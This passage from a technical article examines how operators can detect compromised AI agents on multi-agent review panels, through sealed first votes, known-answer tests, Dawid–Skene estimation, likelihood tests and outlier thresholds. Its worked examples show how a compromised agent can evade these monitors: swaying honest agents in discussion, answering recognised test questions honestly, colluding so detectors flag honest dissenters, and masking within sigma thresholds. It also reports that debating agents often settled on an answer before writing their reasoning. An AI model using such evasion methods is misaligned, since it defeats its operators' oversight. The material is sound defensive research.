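The sizes of these drops are uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each set had only about 15 questions. The compromised agent also ran DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model than the other agents used. Groups that used only the weaker model did much worse at arithmetic even without an attack, so part of the drop probably came from losing the best member. When all the agents ran the same model, accuracy on logical fallacies fell less, from 94% to 78%. A system that labels each message with its true sender and counts each sender once should make this kind of attack harder.

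In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) tested an AI "doctor" against a hostile majority. They gave it 50 questions about common prescriptions and four AI assistants that all recommended the same wrong treatment. They tried three versions of the doctor, then added a verifier agent that checked the prescription before it went out.

| Doctor | Prescriptions that differed from the reference answer |
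|---|---|
| Always accepts the assistants' consensus | 100% |
| Told to respect the majority | 98% |
| Told to reason independently | 98% |
| Told to respect the majority, with a verifier | 0% |

These figures are weaker evidence about persuasion than they seem. The first doctor's score follows from the scoring rule, which counted any difference from the reference answer as harmful, including a different dose. The independent doctor often named the right drug with the wrong dose. It might have made many of the same mistakes without assistants, but the results include no run without an attack. The verifier's perfect score is unsurprising because it had access to the reference answers. The test does support the more modest point that discussion can't sway a check made outside it. For software changes, the closest equivalent is an automated test, though a test catches only the faults its author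 thought of.

### Why the attacker disappears from the final tally

This makes a compromised agent harder to find. Suppose the nine agents review a change that exposes customer records, this time with no gateway to make it safe. Agent 7 is compromised, and agent 4 has made an honest mistake. The log shows the agents' votes before and after discussion, with R for reject and A for approve.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Decision |
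|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | R | R | R | A | R | R | A | R | R | Reject, 7–2 |
| Final vote | A | R | A | A | A | A | A | A | R | Approve, 7–2 |

Five honest agents changed their votes between the first and final votes. On the first vote, a detector that flags anyone who votes against the panel's decision would flag agents 4 and 7, and the operator would have to check two agents to find the attacker. On the final vote, it would flag agents 2 and 9, the only two that were right, while agent 7, the attacker, would look like a reliable member of the majority.

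The swaying rates Burkholz measured give a rough idea of how often this might happen. Suppose that the attacker always votes for the wrong answer, that each honest agent that would have voted correctly has a fixed probability of being swayed by discussion, independently of the others, and that no agent corrects its mistakes.

| Honest agents swayed | Panel wrong | Attacker flagged | Each honest agent flagged |
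|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 94.4% | 19.7% |
| 33% (fully connected) | 55.6% | 44.4% | 36.0% |
| 65% (attacker at the hub) | 95.6% | 4.4% | 26.7% |

Without discussion, the detector flags the attacker almost five times as often as it flags any given honest agent. When discussion sways a third of the honest agents, the two rates are almost the same. When it sways 65%, the detector flags honest agents six times as often as the attacker.

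The swaying rates come from groups of six answering multiple-choice questions, so they may not carry over to a panel of nine reviewing software. Honest agents probably also change their minds together more often than this calculation allows. If the attacker has a 33% chance of swaying all of them and otherwise sways none, the panel is wrong 36.8% of the time. Even then, one compromised agent that can talk does more harm than three that can't, which make the panel wrong 34.5% of the time.

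Discussion hides disagreement even when nobody is attacking. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven AI judges from seven companies decide whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then in three rounds where they saw each other's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of the 291 pieces of code when they first voted, and on 95.2% after one round of discussion. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 91.8% to 92.4%.

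Discussion also removed the disagreement that could have revealed the panel's errors. In the first votes, the panel was wrong on 24 pieces of code. The judges had disagreed on 16 of them, so an operator who checked split votes would have caught two thirds of the errors. After three rounds of discussion, the panel was wrong on 22, and every one of those votes was unanimous. One judge that had spotted a bug changed its vote, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

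Shu started with 600 pieces of code but dropped more than half because at least one judge gave an unreadable answer. This happened most often on contested pieces, so the remaining 291 were easier than average, and the full set began with less agreement (25%). When Shu left out the judge responsible for most of the unreadable answers, unanimity still rose after one round, from 55.4% to 95.3%.

Agreement after discussion is therefore a poor measure of how many agents reached an answer independently. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three agents either debate a question or reconsider it alone for the same number of rounds. Across three models, debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often. In longer debates, the three agents' answers together were worth little more than one independent opinion.

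An agent's account of why it changed its mind may not help the operator much. Batra and colleagues stopped agents right after the agents had read other agents' messages and made them answer before they could write any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer in debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer when stopped. The figure was 22.3% for agents that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning in the transcript may therefore justify a decision the agent had already made.

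### Sealing and logging the first votes

The simplest protection is to record every agent's vote before the discussion starts. The system should seal the votes until all are in, as GenLayer does, and log them where no agent can edit them. Most debate systems already ask each agent for a first answer, so keeping it takes almost no extra work. Recording votes first may also improve the decision, as drafting answers first did in the experiment by Kaesberg and colleagues.

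In one of Shu's control experiments, the judges took a careful second look without seeing anyone else's verdict, and unanimity still rose from 43.2% to 83.6%. That is about four fifths of the increase that a full round of discussion produced. So the operator should log each agent's first answer before any step that asks agents to check their work.

Seeing each other's votes mainly affected which way the judges changed their verdicts. When Shu showed them invented verdicts drawn at random, 89.5% of their changes went towards the invented majority. Showing a running tally during the discussion is therefore risky, especially if a compromised agent could tamper with it. The models also differed widely in how often they changed their verdict after seeing real ones, from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. An operator could use a similar test to find which panel members are easiest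 to sway.

With both sets of votes in the log, the operator can run the detector on the first set, in which the honest agents' votes don't yet reflect the attacker's arguments. Comparing the two sets then shows which agents changed their votes and in which direction. In the nine-agent example, a 7–2 rejection that became a 7–2 approval would be a good reason to have a person review the proposed change before anyone merges it.

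Discussion may improve accuracy too little to justify letting the final vote decide when the panel could include a persuasive attacker. It raised accuracy by less than one point in Shu's experiment, and by about one point or less in the three models that Batra and colleagues tested. For yes-or-no decisions like approving a software change, it is safer to count the sealed votes rather than the final vote, and to use the discussion to help a human reviewer understand split votes.

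Sealing the first votes does not protect against an instruction hidden in the software change, because every agent reads the change before it votes. An attacker can also cast an honest first vote, then argue for the wrong answer during the discussion. If it then switches its final vote, it appears in the log as one more agent that changed its mind, and its votes look the same as those of the honest agents it persuaded. If the sealed votes decide the outcome, though, the only vote this attacker controls is counted as an honest one.

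## Choosing what each vote is compared with

With a sealed log of first votes, an operator can start to build a detector. The first decision is what to compare the votes with, because this determines which attackers the detector can catch and which honest agents it will wrongly flag. There are six main candidates. In the formulas below, *v*ᵢⱼ is agent *i*'s vote on change *j* (1 to approve, 0 to reject), *W* is the number of votes in the period under review, and **1**[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

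### The panel's own decision

The cheapest reference is the decision the panel has just made, *d*ⱼ. Engineers who work on sensor networks have used it for years, because a faulty or hijacked sensor poses much the same problem as a compromised agent. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, describes a reputation score that counts how often each sensor's report matches the network's decision:

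$$\Gamma_i = \sum_{j=1}^{W} \mathbf{1}[v_{ij} = d_j]$$

The network drops every sensor whose score is below a threshold and decides again using the remaining reports. The only extra requirement is keeping a log, and the method can work well. Kallas cites a version for radios that jointly judge whether a frequency is free. With majority voting and fewer than 40% of the radios compromised, it could isolate more than 95% of the attackers while isolating almost no honest radios. In a simulation of 100 sensors, 20 of them compromised, *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) found that the chance of mislabelling an honest sensor fell towards zero as reports accumulated.

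The score fails when the attackers win the votes. The table shows how often each kind of agent agrees with the nine-agent panel's decision if the compromised agents always vote for the wrong answer.

| Compromised agents | Honest agent agrees | Compromised agent agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 100% |

Four compromised agents are still a minority, but they have better reputations than the honest agents. An operator who dropped the lowest scorers would therefore remove honest agents and give the attacker control of the panel.

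Sensor researchers often assume a weaker attacker who doesn't know the right answer and can only reverse their own sensor's reading. Four such attackers would agree with the panel 52.9% of the time and honest agents 68.0%, so the attackers would still score as more suspicious. But someone who has hidden a back door in a software change knows the right answer, so the table is the better guide.

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) applies a graded version of the same idea to people who label data online. On every question that splits the voters, each side divides one penalty point equally among its members. In an 8–1 vote the lone dissenter gets a full point and the others get an eighth each, while in a 5–4 vote the penalties are 0.25 and 0.2, so a close vote penalizes no one heavily. On five real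 datasets, removing up to ten of the worst scorers made standard methods of combining the labels 9.8% more accurate on average. The method needs an honest majority, and it does not reliably distinguish an attacker from an honest worker who is bad at the job.

### Questions with known answers

The operator can avoid relying on the panel by mixing in changes whose right answer, *y*ⱼ, is already known, without telling the agents which ones they are. The score is the share of these *K* changes that the agent gets right:

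$$A_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[v_{ij} = y_j]$$

An honest agent on the nine-agent panel averages 80%, however many of its colleagues are compromised. A compromised agent that flips its vote with probability *f* averages 80% − 60% × *f*, which is 50% if it flips half its votes and 20% if it always flips. This follows from the error formula for sensors in *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015).

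A small example shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Suppose a panel of five agents reviews six old changes whose faults are known. Agents 4 and 5 are compromised and approve any change that adds a new web address. Changes 1 to 4 each add one. Both agents vote honestly on changes 5 and 6.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Agrees with panel | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | R | R | R | R | A | R | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
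| Agent 2 | A | R | A | R | A | R | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Agent 3 | R | A | R | R | A | R | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Agent 4 | A | A | A | A | A | R | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Agent 5 | A | A | A | A | A | R | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Panel's decision | A | A | A | R | A | R | | |
| Right answer | R | R | R | R | A | R | | |

On each of changes 1 to 3, one honest agent's mistake gave the attackers a majority. A detector that compares votes with the panel's decision therefore flags agent 1, the only agent that got everything right. The graded penalties also rank agent 1 worst, with an average of 0.46 on the four split votes against 0.38 for agents 4 and 5. Comparing votes with the known answers flags agents 4 and 5 instead.

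Known answers take the most work of any reference, since someone has to establish them and the agents have to spend time on changes that don't need a decision. Agents' scores also become precise only slowly as questions are added. With 25 questions, an honest agent's score has a standard deviation of eight percentage points. Known answers also help show how much weight each agent's vote deserves. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a small set of them was usually more useful for calibrating every AI judge than for picking out the most accurate ones.

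Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, say that good test questions should have clear answers, look like ordinary questions, rarely repeat, and be spread evenly over the possible answers. The even spread matters a great deal for a panel. If nine changes in ten are good, a compromised agent that approves everything is right 90% of the time, more often than an honest agent. Scoring good and bad changes separately exposes it, because it gets every bad change wrong.

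An attacker that can recognise the test questions will answer them honestly. Checco and colleagues built a browser plug-in that let crowd workers recognise them. It sent a fingerprint of each question to a shared server, which looked for questions that turned up unusually often. Test questions are expensive, so there are few of them and they recur. A panel of agents is slightly better protected than a crowd of workers, because every agent sees every change and only a change that repeats over time stands out. But an agent might also recognise an old change from its training data or from a date in the file.

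Test questions can also miss an attack because they don't trigger it. An agent that has a dormant trojan or obeys instructions hidden in submitted changes will pass an ordinary test. Some of the planted changes should therefore contain copies of known attacks.

### The agent's own past votes

A detector can also compare an agent with its former self. The simplest score is the change in its approval rate:

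$$S_i = a_i^{\text{recent}} - a_i^{\text{past}}$$

where *a*ᵢ is the share of changes that agent *i* approved. This needs no right answers and does not depend on the other agents, so it still works if most of the panel is compromised. It suits attacks that begin at a particular moment, such as a poisoned memory or a tool server that turns malicious.

How easy the attack is to detect depends on what share of the changes are good. If 90% are good, an honest agent approves 74% of all changes. An agent that starts reversing every vote drops to 26%, which is easy to detect. An agent that starts approving every bad change but still votes honestly on good ones rises only to 82%. If half the changes are good, an honest agent and one that reverses every vote both approve 50%, so the score doesn't reveal the attack.

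Replaying old changes solves that problem. The operator sends the agent *K* changes it has judged before and counts how often it repeats its earlier vote. An agent that is right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent from run to run, repeats its vote on 68% of them. If it has since started reversing its votes, it repeats only 32% of them. Real models probably repeat their own mistakes, which would widen the gap.

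Comparing an agent's votes with its own past votes can't catch a trojan that came with the model, because an agent compromised from its first day has no honest past to compare with. This comparison also raises false alarms whenever a supplier updates a model or the company starts writing a different kind of software. Long-running detectors need a way to handle such drift.

### Accuracy inferred from the votes alone

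If nobody knows the right answers, it may still be possible to estimate them and the agents' accuracy together, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts with a guess at the answers and estimates each agent's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the agents that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

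Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, set out the simple version, in which each agent has a single accuracy *p*ᵢ. Let *q*ⱼ be the estimated probability that change *j* deserves approval. One round has two steps:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W} \big[\,q_j v_{ij} + (1-q_j)(1-v_{ij})\,\big]$$

$$\frac{q_j}{1-q_j} = \prod_{i \text{ approves}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\times \prod_{i \text{ rejects}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

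The first step scores each agent by comparing its votes with the current answers. The second step takes a new vote on each change. Each agent's vote multiplies the odds on its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), as in the best weighted vote. An agent's score is its final *p*ᵢ.

If the panel's decisions are the starting guess in the five-agent table, each agent's estimated accuracy is its rate of agreement with the panel, which is 3/6, 4/6 or 5/6. An agent at 5/6 multiplies the odds by 5, and an agent at 4/6 multiplies them by 2. Agent 1 is always right, but it is at 3/6, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and its vote has no effect.

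On change 1, agents 2, 4 and 5 approve (5 × 5 × 5 = 125) and agents 1 and 3 reject (1 × 2 = 2), so the odds are 62.5 to 1 in favour of approval, or 98.4%. Change 3 has the same votes. On change 2 the odds are 50 to 5, or 90.9%. Change 4 is the only harmful web address that the panel stopped. Agents 4 and 5 approve it (5 × 5 = 25) and the three honest agents reject it (1 × 5 × 2 = 10), so the new estimate is 71.4% for approval, which overturns the panel's correct decision. The panel was unanimous on changes 5 and 6, and both keep their labels at 99.6%.

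Scoring the agents against these new answers completes the circle:

| Agent | Starting estimate | After one round | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 54% | 83% |
| 4 and 5 | 83% | 93% | 33% |

Further rounds push agents 4 and 5 to 100% and agent 1 down to 33%. The final labels are exactly the attackers' votes.

A better starting guess would not fix this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, point out that the method can get stuck on a poor solution, and they compute a good starting point from how the answers of three groups of workers vary together. But in this example the wrong labelling fits the votes better than the true one. When each agent's accuracy is set to suit the labelling best, the attackers' labels make the observed votes about 11 times as likely as the true labels do. The method assumes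 that agents err independently, and under that assumption two agents that always agree are probably both right. The full version of the method, which estimates separate accuracies for good and bad changes, reaches the same labels here after a few more rounds.

The method can also reverse every label at once. Swapping all the answers and replacing each accuracy *p* with 1 − *p* explains the votes equally well, so a further rule is needed to choose between the two solutions. Gao and Zhou choose the solution with average agent accuracy above one half. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses the one that agrees better with the majority votes. Both rules choose wrongly if attackers dominate the panel. In the five-agent example, the true average accuracy is 63%, so requiring an average above one half would not have helped.

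When its assumptions hold, the Dawid–Skene method can be far more accurate than a majority vote. Gao and Zhou consider a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else tosses a coin. If the number of experts is the square root of the size of the crowd, a majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time, which matches Penrose's result for a voting bloc. With fewer experts than that, a large crowd's majority vote is little better than a coin toss. The Dawid–Skene method can still find the experts, because they agree with each other more than chance would predict. But colluding attackers do too, and the votes alone do not show whether such a group is made up of experts or attackers.

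Researchers have tried to relax the assumption of independence. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* gives an algorithm that can estimate workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly, but the rest must still err independently. AI agents are unlikely to do so. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts cause AI judges to share many failures.

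### The usual pattern of honest votes

An operator who knows how honest agents tend to vote can calculate how unlikely a given agent's votes would be if it were honest. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes this for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better. In the attack it considers, someone works out which model wrote each answer and always votes for a favourite. The researchers could identify the model with more than 95% accuracy, and in simulations, around a thousand votes could move a model up or down the ranking.

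The proposed test multiplies together the probabilities that an honest voter would have cast each vote, and turns the result into a score:

$$T_i = -2\sum_{j=1}^{W} \ln \Pr(v_{ij} \mid \text{honest})$$

A high score means the suspect's voting record is unlikely. The detector simulates many honest voters and flags the suspect if fewer than 1% of them score at least as high.

Suppose honest agents on the software panel approve only 20% of changes that touch customer records. Approving one adds 3.2 to an agent's score, and rejecting one adds 0.4. Over 20 such changes, an honest agent averages 20 and an agent that approves all of them scores 64. An agent that rejects all 20 scores 9, because it always casts the more likely vote. An honest agent would reject all 20 only about 1% of the time, but a test that flags only high scores would miss this. Kallas describes a detector for radio networks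 that also flags members whose reports are too close to the others', as well as those whose reports are too far from them.

On Chatbot Arena, whether the test caught attackers depended on what they knew. The researchers measured how many malicious votes a user could cast before being caught. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite model wasn't involved. Attackers who followed the site's public ranking on those votes easily avoided detection, since they could see from it how an honest visitor would probably vote.

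The researchers then added random noise to the published ranking, so that an attacker who copied it would also copy the errors. The detector knows both the true ratings and the noisy ones, and compares how likely the votes are under each:

$$\Lambda_i = \frac{\Pr(\text{votes} \mid \text{noisy ratings})}{\Pr(\text{votes} \mid \text{true ratings})}$$

This also caught the imitators, and more noise made detection easier. But the noise made the public ranking less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a site that exists to publish one. A software panel doesn't have to publish a ranking, so its operator can instead keep the honest approval rates where no agent can read them.

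Because the pattern comes from outside the current vote, this reference can work even if most of the panel is compromised. But the pattern must come from a trustworthy source, such as test runs with clean copies of the models. This method also can't detect an attack that leaves the pattern unchanged. Kallas gives the example of an attacker that reverses every report in a setting where both answers are equally common and equally hard to get right. Comparing an agent's votes with its own past approval rate misses this attack for the same reason.

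### Agreement between pairs of agents

The references so far judge agents one at a time, but colluding agents may be easier to find together. A pair's score is how often agents *i* and *k* agree, minus how often they would be expected to agree if both were honest:

$$C_{ik} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W} \mathbf{1}[v_{ij} = v_{kj}] - b_{ik}$$

In the five-agent table, agents 4 and 5 agree on all six changes, more than any other pair, so this score points to the right agents without any known answers. The evidence is thin, though, because agents 1 and 3, both honest, agree on five.

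The expected agreement, *b*ᵢₖ, is hard to estimate. Two independent agents that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of changes. But AI agents are not independent, and several measurements suggest that they agree much more often.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs agreed more often when they shared a company or an architecture. They also agreed more often when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies, so an operator who picks the best models also tends to pick models that make the same mistakes.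 One pair from different companies, with no public link between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and would look like obvious colluders on a panel.

More recent figures are no lower. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

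If two agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors have correlation ρ, they agree on 68% + 32% × ρ of changes. A correlation of 0.77 would give 93% agreement. Two independent agents that collude on one change in ten, and otherwise vote honestly, agree on only 71%. A detector that assumed independence would therefore flag an honest pair of similar models well before it flagged the colluding pair.

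The operator can measure *b*ᵢₖ by running clean copies of both models on similar changes. The detector then checks whether the two agents agree more often than their models normally do. But if a pair normally agrees on 93% of changes, colluding on one in ten raises that rate by less than a percentage point, so detecting the collusion would take a very long record of votes. Nine agents also form 36 pairs, and each pair adds another chance of a false alarm.

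Asking agents for more than a yes or no would help detect poisoned votes. Two agents that wrongly approve a change cast the same vote whatever their reasons, but if they had to name its most serious fault, they could give different wrong answers. If two unrelated models give the same unusual wrong answer, that is much stronger evidence of poisoning than the same wrong vote, as long as clean copies of the models don't give that answer too.

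### When the minority is right

Most of these scores count against an agent that sees something its colleagues have missed, even though a panel is supposed to benefit from such observations. In the five-agent example, comparing votes with the panel's decision singled out the best reviewer.

How serious this is depends on how often dissenters are right. On a panel of nine honest agents with independent errors, only 4% of votes against the decision are correct, so treating dissent as a bad sign is reasonable. It is less reasonable if some questions are harder than others. With the earlier mix of easy and hard changes, in which a quarter are so hard that every agent guesses, 28% of dissenting votes are correct, nearly all of them on the hard ones.

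Shared errors make the problem worse. In the Colombian law test, at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On about 14% of questions, the majority vote missed the right answer although at least one model had it. Not all of those right answers reflected real insight, since fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time if each question had four options. But because the best model outscored the majority, a detector that scored it by agreement would have penalized it on some questions where it was right and the majority vote was not.

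Judging an agent over many votes, rather than on a single dissent, protects an honest agent whose correct dissents are scattered among ordinary votes, but it doesn't protect a specialist. Gao and Zhou give an example in which half the workers are good at common questions and only guess on rare ones, while the other half are the reverse. The Dawid–Skene method gives most weight to the first half and gets many of the rare questions wrong, whereas a simple majority vote does well on both kinds. A security expert on a panel that mostly reviews cosmetic changes could be in the same position as the second half.

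Another response is to penalise dissent less on close votes, as Jagabathula and colleagues do. This protects agents that disagree about hard changes, where disagreement is normal. It penalises a lone dissenter most, which is usually justified. With the mix of easy and hard changes above, an agent that votes alone against eight others is right only about one time in 68. But that figure holds only if the other eight judged separately. If they all run similar models and share a blind spot, the lone dissenter may be the only independent opinion on the panel.

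The best reply is to find out who was right. The operator can have a person or an automated test check a random sample of split votes, then score the agents against the verified answer instead of the panel's decision. An agent that found a real flaw gets credit, and the agents that outvoted it lose some credit. This takes less work than creating test questions from scratch, and it uses real changes, which an attacker has no reason to treat as tests. The sample should also include some unanimous votes, because agents that all make the same mistake produce no split to check.

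Until the results of those checks are available, a low agreement score justifies examining an agent's votes but is weak grounds for replacing the agent. Routinely replacing the agents that disagree most will leave the operator with a panel of models that tend to vote the same way. Such a panel produces fewer false alarms, but each new attack is more likely to work on all of its models.

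## Setting an alarm threshold within one panel

Whichever reference the operator picks, the detector produces a deviation score for each agent and needs a threshold at which to flag one. A common choice is to let the panel set its own. The detector takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all the agents' scores and flags agent *i* if

$$D_i > \mu + k\sigma$$

where *D*ᵢ is the agent's score and *k* is usually 2 or 3. The operator doesn't need to know how often honest agents err, and the threshold moves by itself when the changes get harder.

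Suppose someone has checked 50 of the changes the nine-agent panel voted on, and each agent's score is its number of wrong votes. The eight honest agents score 6, 7, 8, 10, 10, 12, 13 and 14. Agent 7, which is compromised and reverses 60% of its votes, scores 28. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 6.2, so a two-sigma rule (*k* = 2) flags scores above 24.4 and catches agent 7. A three-sigma rule flags only scores above 30.6, so it misses agent 7. Even if agent 7 voted wrongly every time, the three-sigma rule would miss it, because its score of 50 would raise the threshold to 52.9.

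Now suppose the attacker also controls agent 4, one of the two agents that had 10 wrong votes, and it too scores 28. The two-sigma threshold rises to 29.8, so the detector flags neither agent. Statisticians call this masking, which *Outliagnostics* (2019) describes as one outlier hiding a second that would stand out if the first were removed.

### How many agents the rule can flag

There is an exact limit on how many agents the rule can flag at once. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *BE-CTDE*, prove that with *n* agents it is

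$$F_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{n}{1+k^2} \right\rceil - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The proof takes five steps.

1. Subtract the mean from every score. The results, *x*ᵢ, add up to zero, and by the definition of the standard deviation their squares add up to *n*σ².
2. Suppose the rule flags *F* agents. Each has *x*ᵢ > *k*σ, so together they add up to some total *a* that is greater than *Fk*σ. The other *n* − *F* agents must add up to −*a*.
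3. The squares of *m* numbers with a given total are smallest when the numbers are all equal, and then they add up to the total squared, divided by *m*. Applying this to both groups gives

$$n\sigma^2 \;\ge\; \frac{a^2}{F} + \frac{a^2}{n-F} \;=\; \frac{a^2\, n}{F(n-F)}$$

4. Since *a* is greater than *Fk*σ, the right-hand side is greater than *k*²σ²*nF*/(*n* − *F*).
5. Dividing both sides by *n*σ² leaves 1 > *k*²*F*/(*n* − *F*), which rearranges to *F* < *n*/(1 + *k*²). The formula gives the largest whole number below that.

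A panel reaches the limit when all the flagged agents share one high score and all the others share one low score.

| *k* | Most flags among 9 agents | Smallest panel that can flag 1 | Smallest panel that can flag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 31 |

On the nine-agent panel, a two-sigma rule can flag at most one agent, and a three-sigma rule can never flag any. If a trojan in a shared model compromises three agents, the panel would need at least 16 agents for a two-sigma rule to be able to flag all three. Larger panels allow more flags, but the share of agents flagged always stays below 1/(1 + *k*²), where *k* is the threshold in standard deviations. For a two-sigma rule this limit is a fifth, so the rule can't flag all the attackers at once if they make up a fifth or more of the panel.

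Huang and colleagues studied agents that found paths across a grid and did not vote. Their score measured how far an agent's moves strayed from those a shared policy recommended. They used *k* = 1.5 with eight agents, three or five of them adversaries, so their detector could flag at most two agents in any round. The proof uses only the mean and standard deviation of the scores, so the limit holds for any kind of score.

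*Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) gives an earlier version of the same arithmetic, prompted by data on more than 600,000 disk drives in groups of 14. No drive was ever more than 3.474 standard deviations from its group's mean. That is the largest deviation mathematically possible in a group of 14, though the team that supplied the data had attributed the limit to physical constraints. The maximum is lower when a group has more than one slow disk.

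Lowering *k* lets the rule flag more agents at once, but it also increases the number of honest agents flagged. If honest scores follow a normal curve, a two-sigma rule (*k* = 2) flags at least one agent on about 15% of nine-agent panels where every agent is honest. At *k* = 1.5, the rule flags an average of 0.64 honest agents each time it runs.

### Keeping attackers out of the yardstick

One remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), because a few extreme scores can't move either one far. The MAD is the median of the scores' distances from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores follow a normal curve. When agents 4 and 7 both score 28, the median is 12 and the MAD is 4, so the threshold at *k* = 2 is 23.9 and the detector flags both agents.

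The same idea helps when a panel's output is a number. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that one badly biased AI judge can shift a panel's average score without limit, while a type of median withstands any number of faulty judges short of half. But withstanding faulty judges doesn't guarantee detecting them. If four compromised agents have scores of 28 and five honest agents have scores of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, the median is 14, the highest honest score, and the MAD is 8, the full range of honest scores. The threshold rises to 37.7, so none of the compromised agents is flagged.

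A second remedy is to leave out the agent under test and compare it with the mean and standard deviation of the other eight. An agent can then no longer mask itself, but it can still mask its accomplices. The rule can flag at most (*n* − 1)/(1 + *k*²) agents, rounded up, which is two for a two-sigma rule on nine agents and one for a three-sigma rule. Leaving an agent out is mathematically the same as lowering *k*, so the gain is smaller than it looks. On a panel of nine, the three-sigma version flags the same agents as the ordinary two-sigma rule.

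The detector can also remove the most extreme agent, recalculate, and repeat. *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a version that needs only an upper limit on the number of outliers. When agents 4 and 7 both score 28, the first step finds nothing because the statistic, 1.67, is below the critical value of 2.22. After one of them is removed, the other's statistic is 2.26, above the new critical value of 2.13, so the test reports two outliers. The critical values are approximations designed for larger samples, so the false alarm rate is only approximate on a panel of nine.

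*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It compares each agent with its healthy-looking neighbours, leaving out the agent itself, and measures the spread only on the good side of the median, down to the 25th percentile. Undetected bad agents are on the other side, so they distort this spread less.

The last option is a fixed baseline from outside the panel. If honest agents are wrong 20% of the time in clean test runs, their scores over 50 votes average 10 with a standard deviation of 2.8, whatever the attackers do. The table compares the thresholds at *k* = 2. The compromised agents all score 28, so the detector catches them with any threshold below 28. None of the rules flags an honest agent in this example.

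| Yardstick | 1 compromised | 2 compromised | 4 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 24.4 | 29.8 | 36.4 |
| The same, leaving out the agent under test | 15.4 | 25.3 | 34.7 |
| Median and MAD | 18.9 | 23.9 | 37.7 |
| Median and spread on its good side (also × 1.4826) | 15.9 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Fixed baseline | 15.7 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

The fixed baseline does best here only because the example assumes it is correct. If a month's changes were harder than usual and honest agents were wrong 30% of the time, the old baseline's three-sigma threshold of 19 or more wrong votes would flag 14% of honest agents instead of 0.25%. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of failure in tests with six agents, after switching two of them to a much weaker model. With one pair of models, a fixed threshold wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, while the researchers' method of comparing each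 agent with its neighbours isolated none of them and still caught both weak ones. The tests covered faults, not attacks, and a group of attackers could deliberately distort the comparison.

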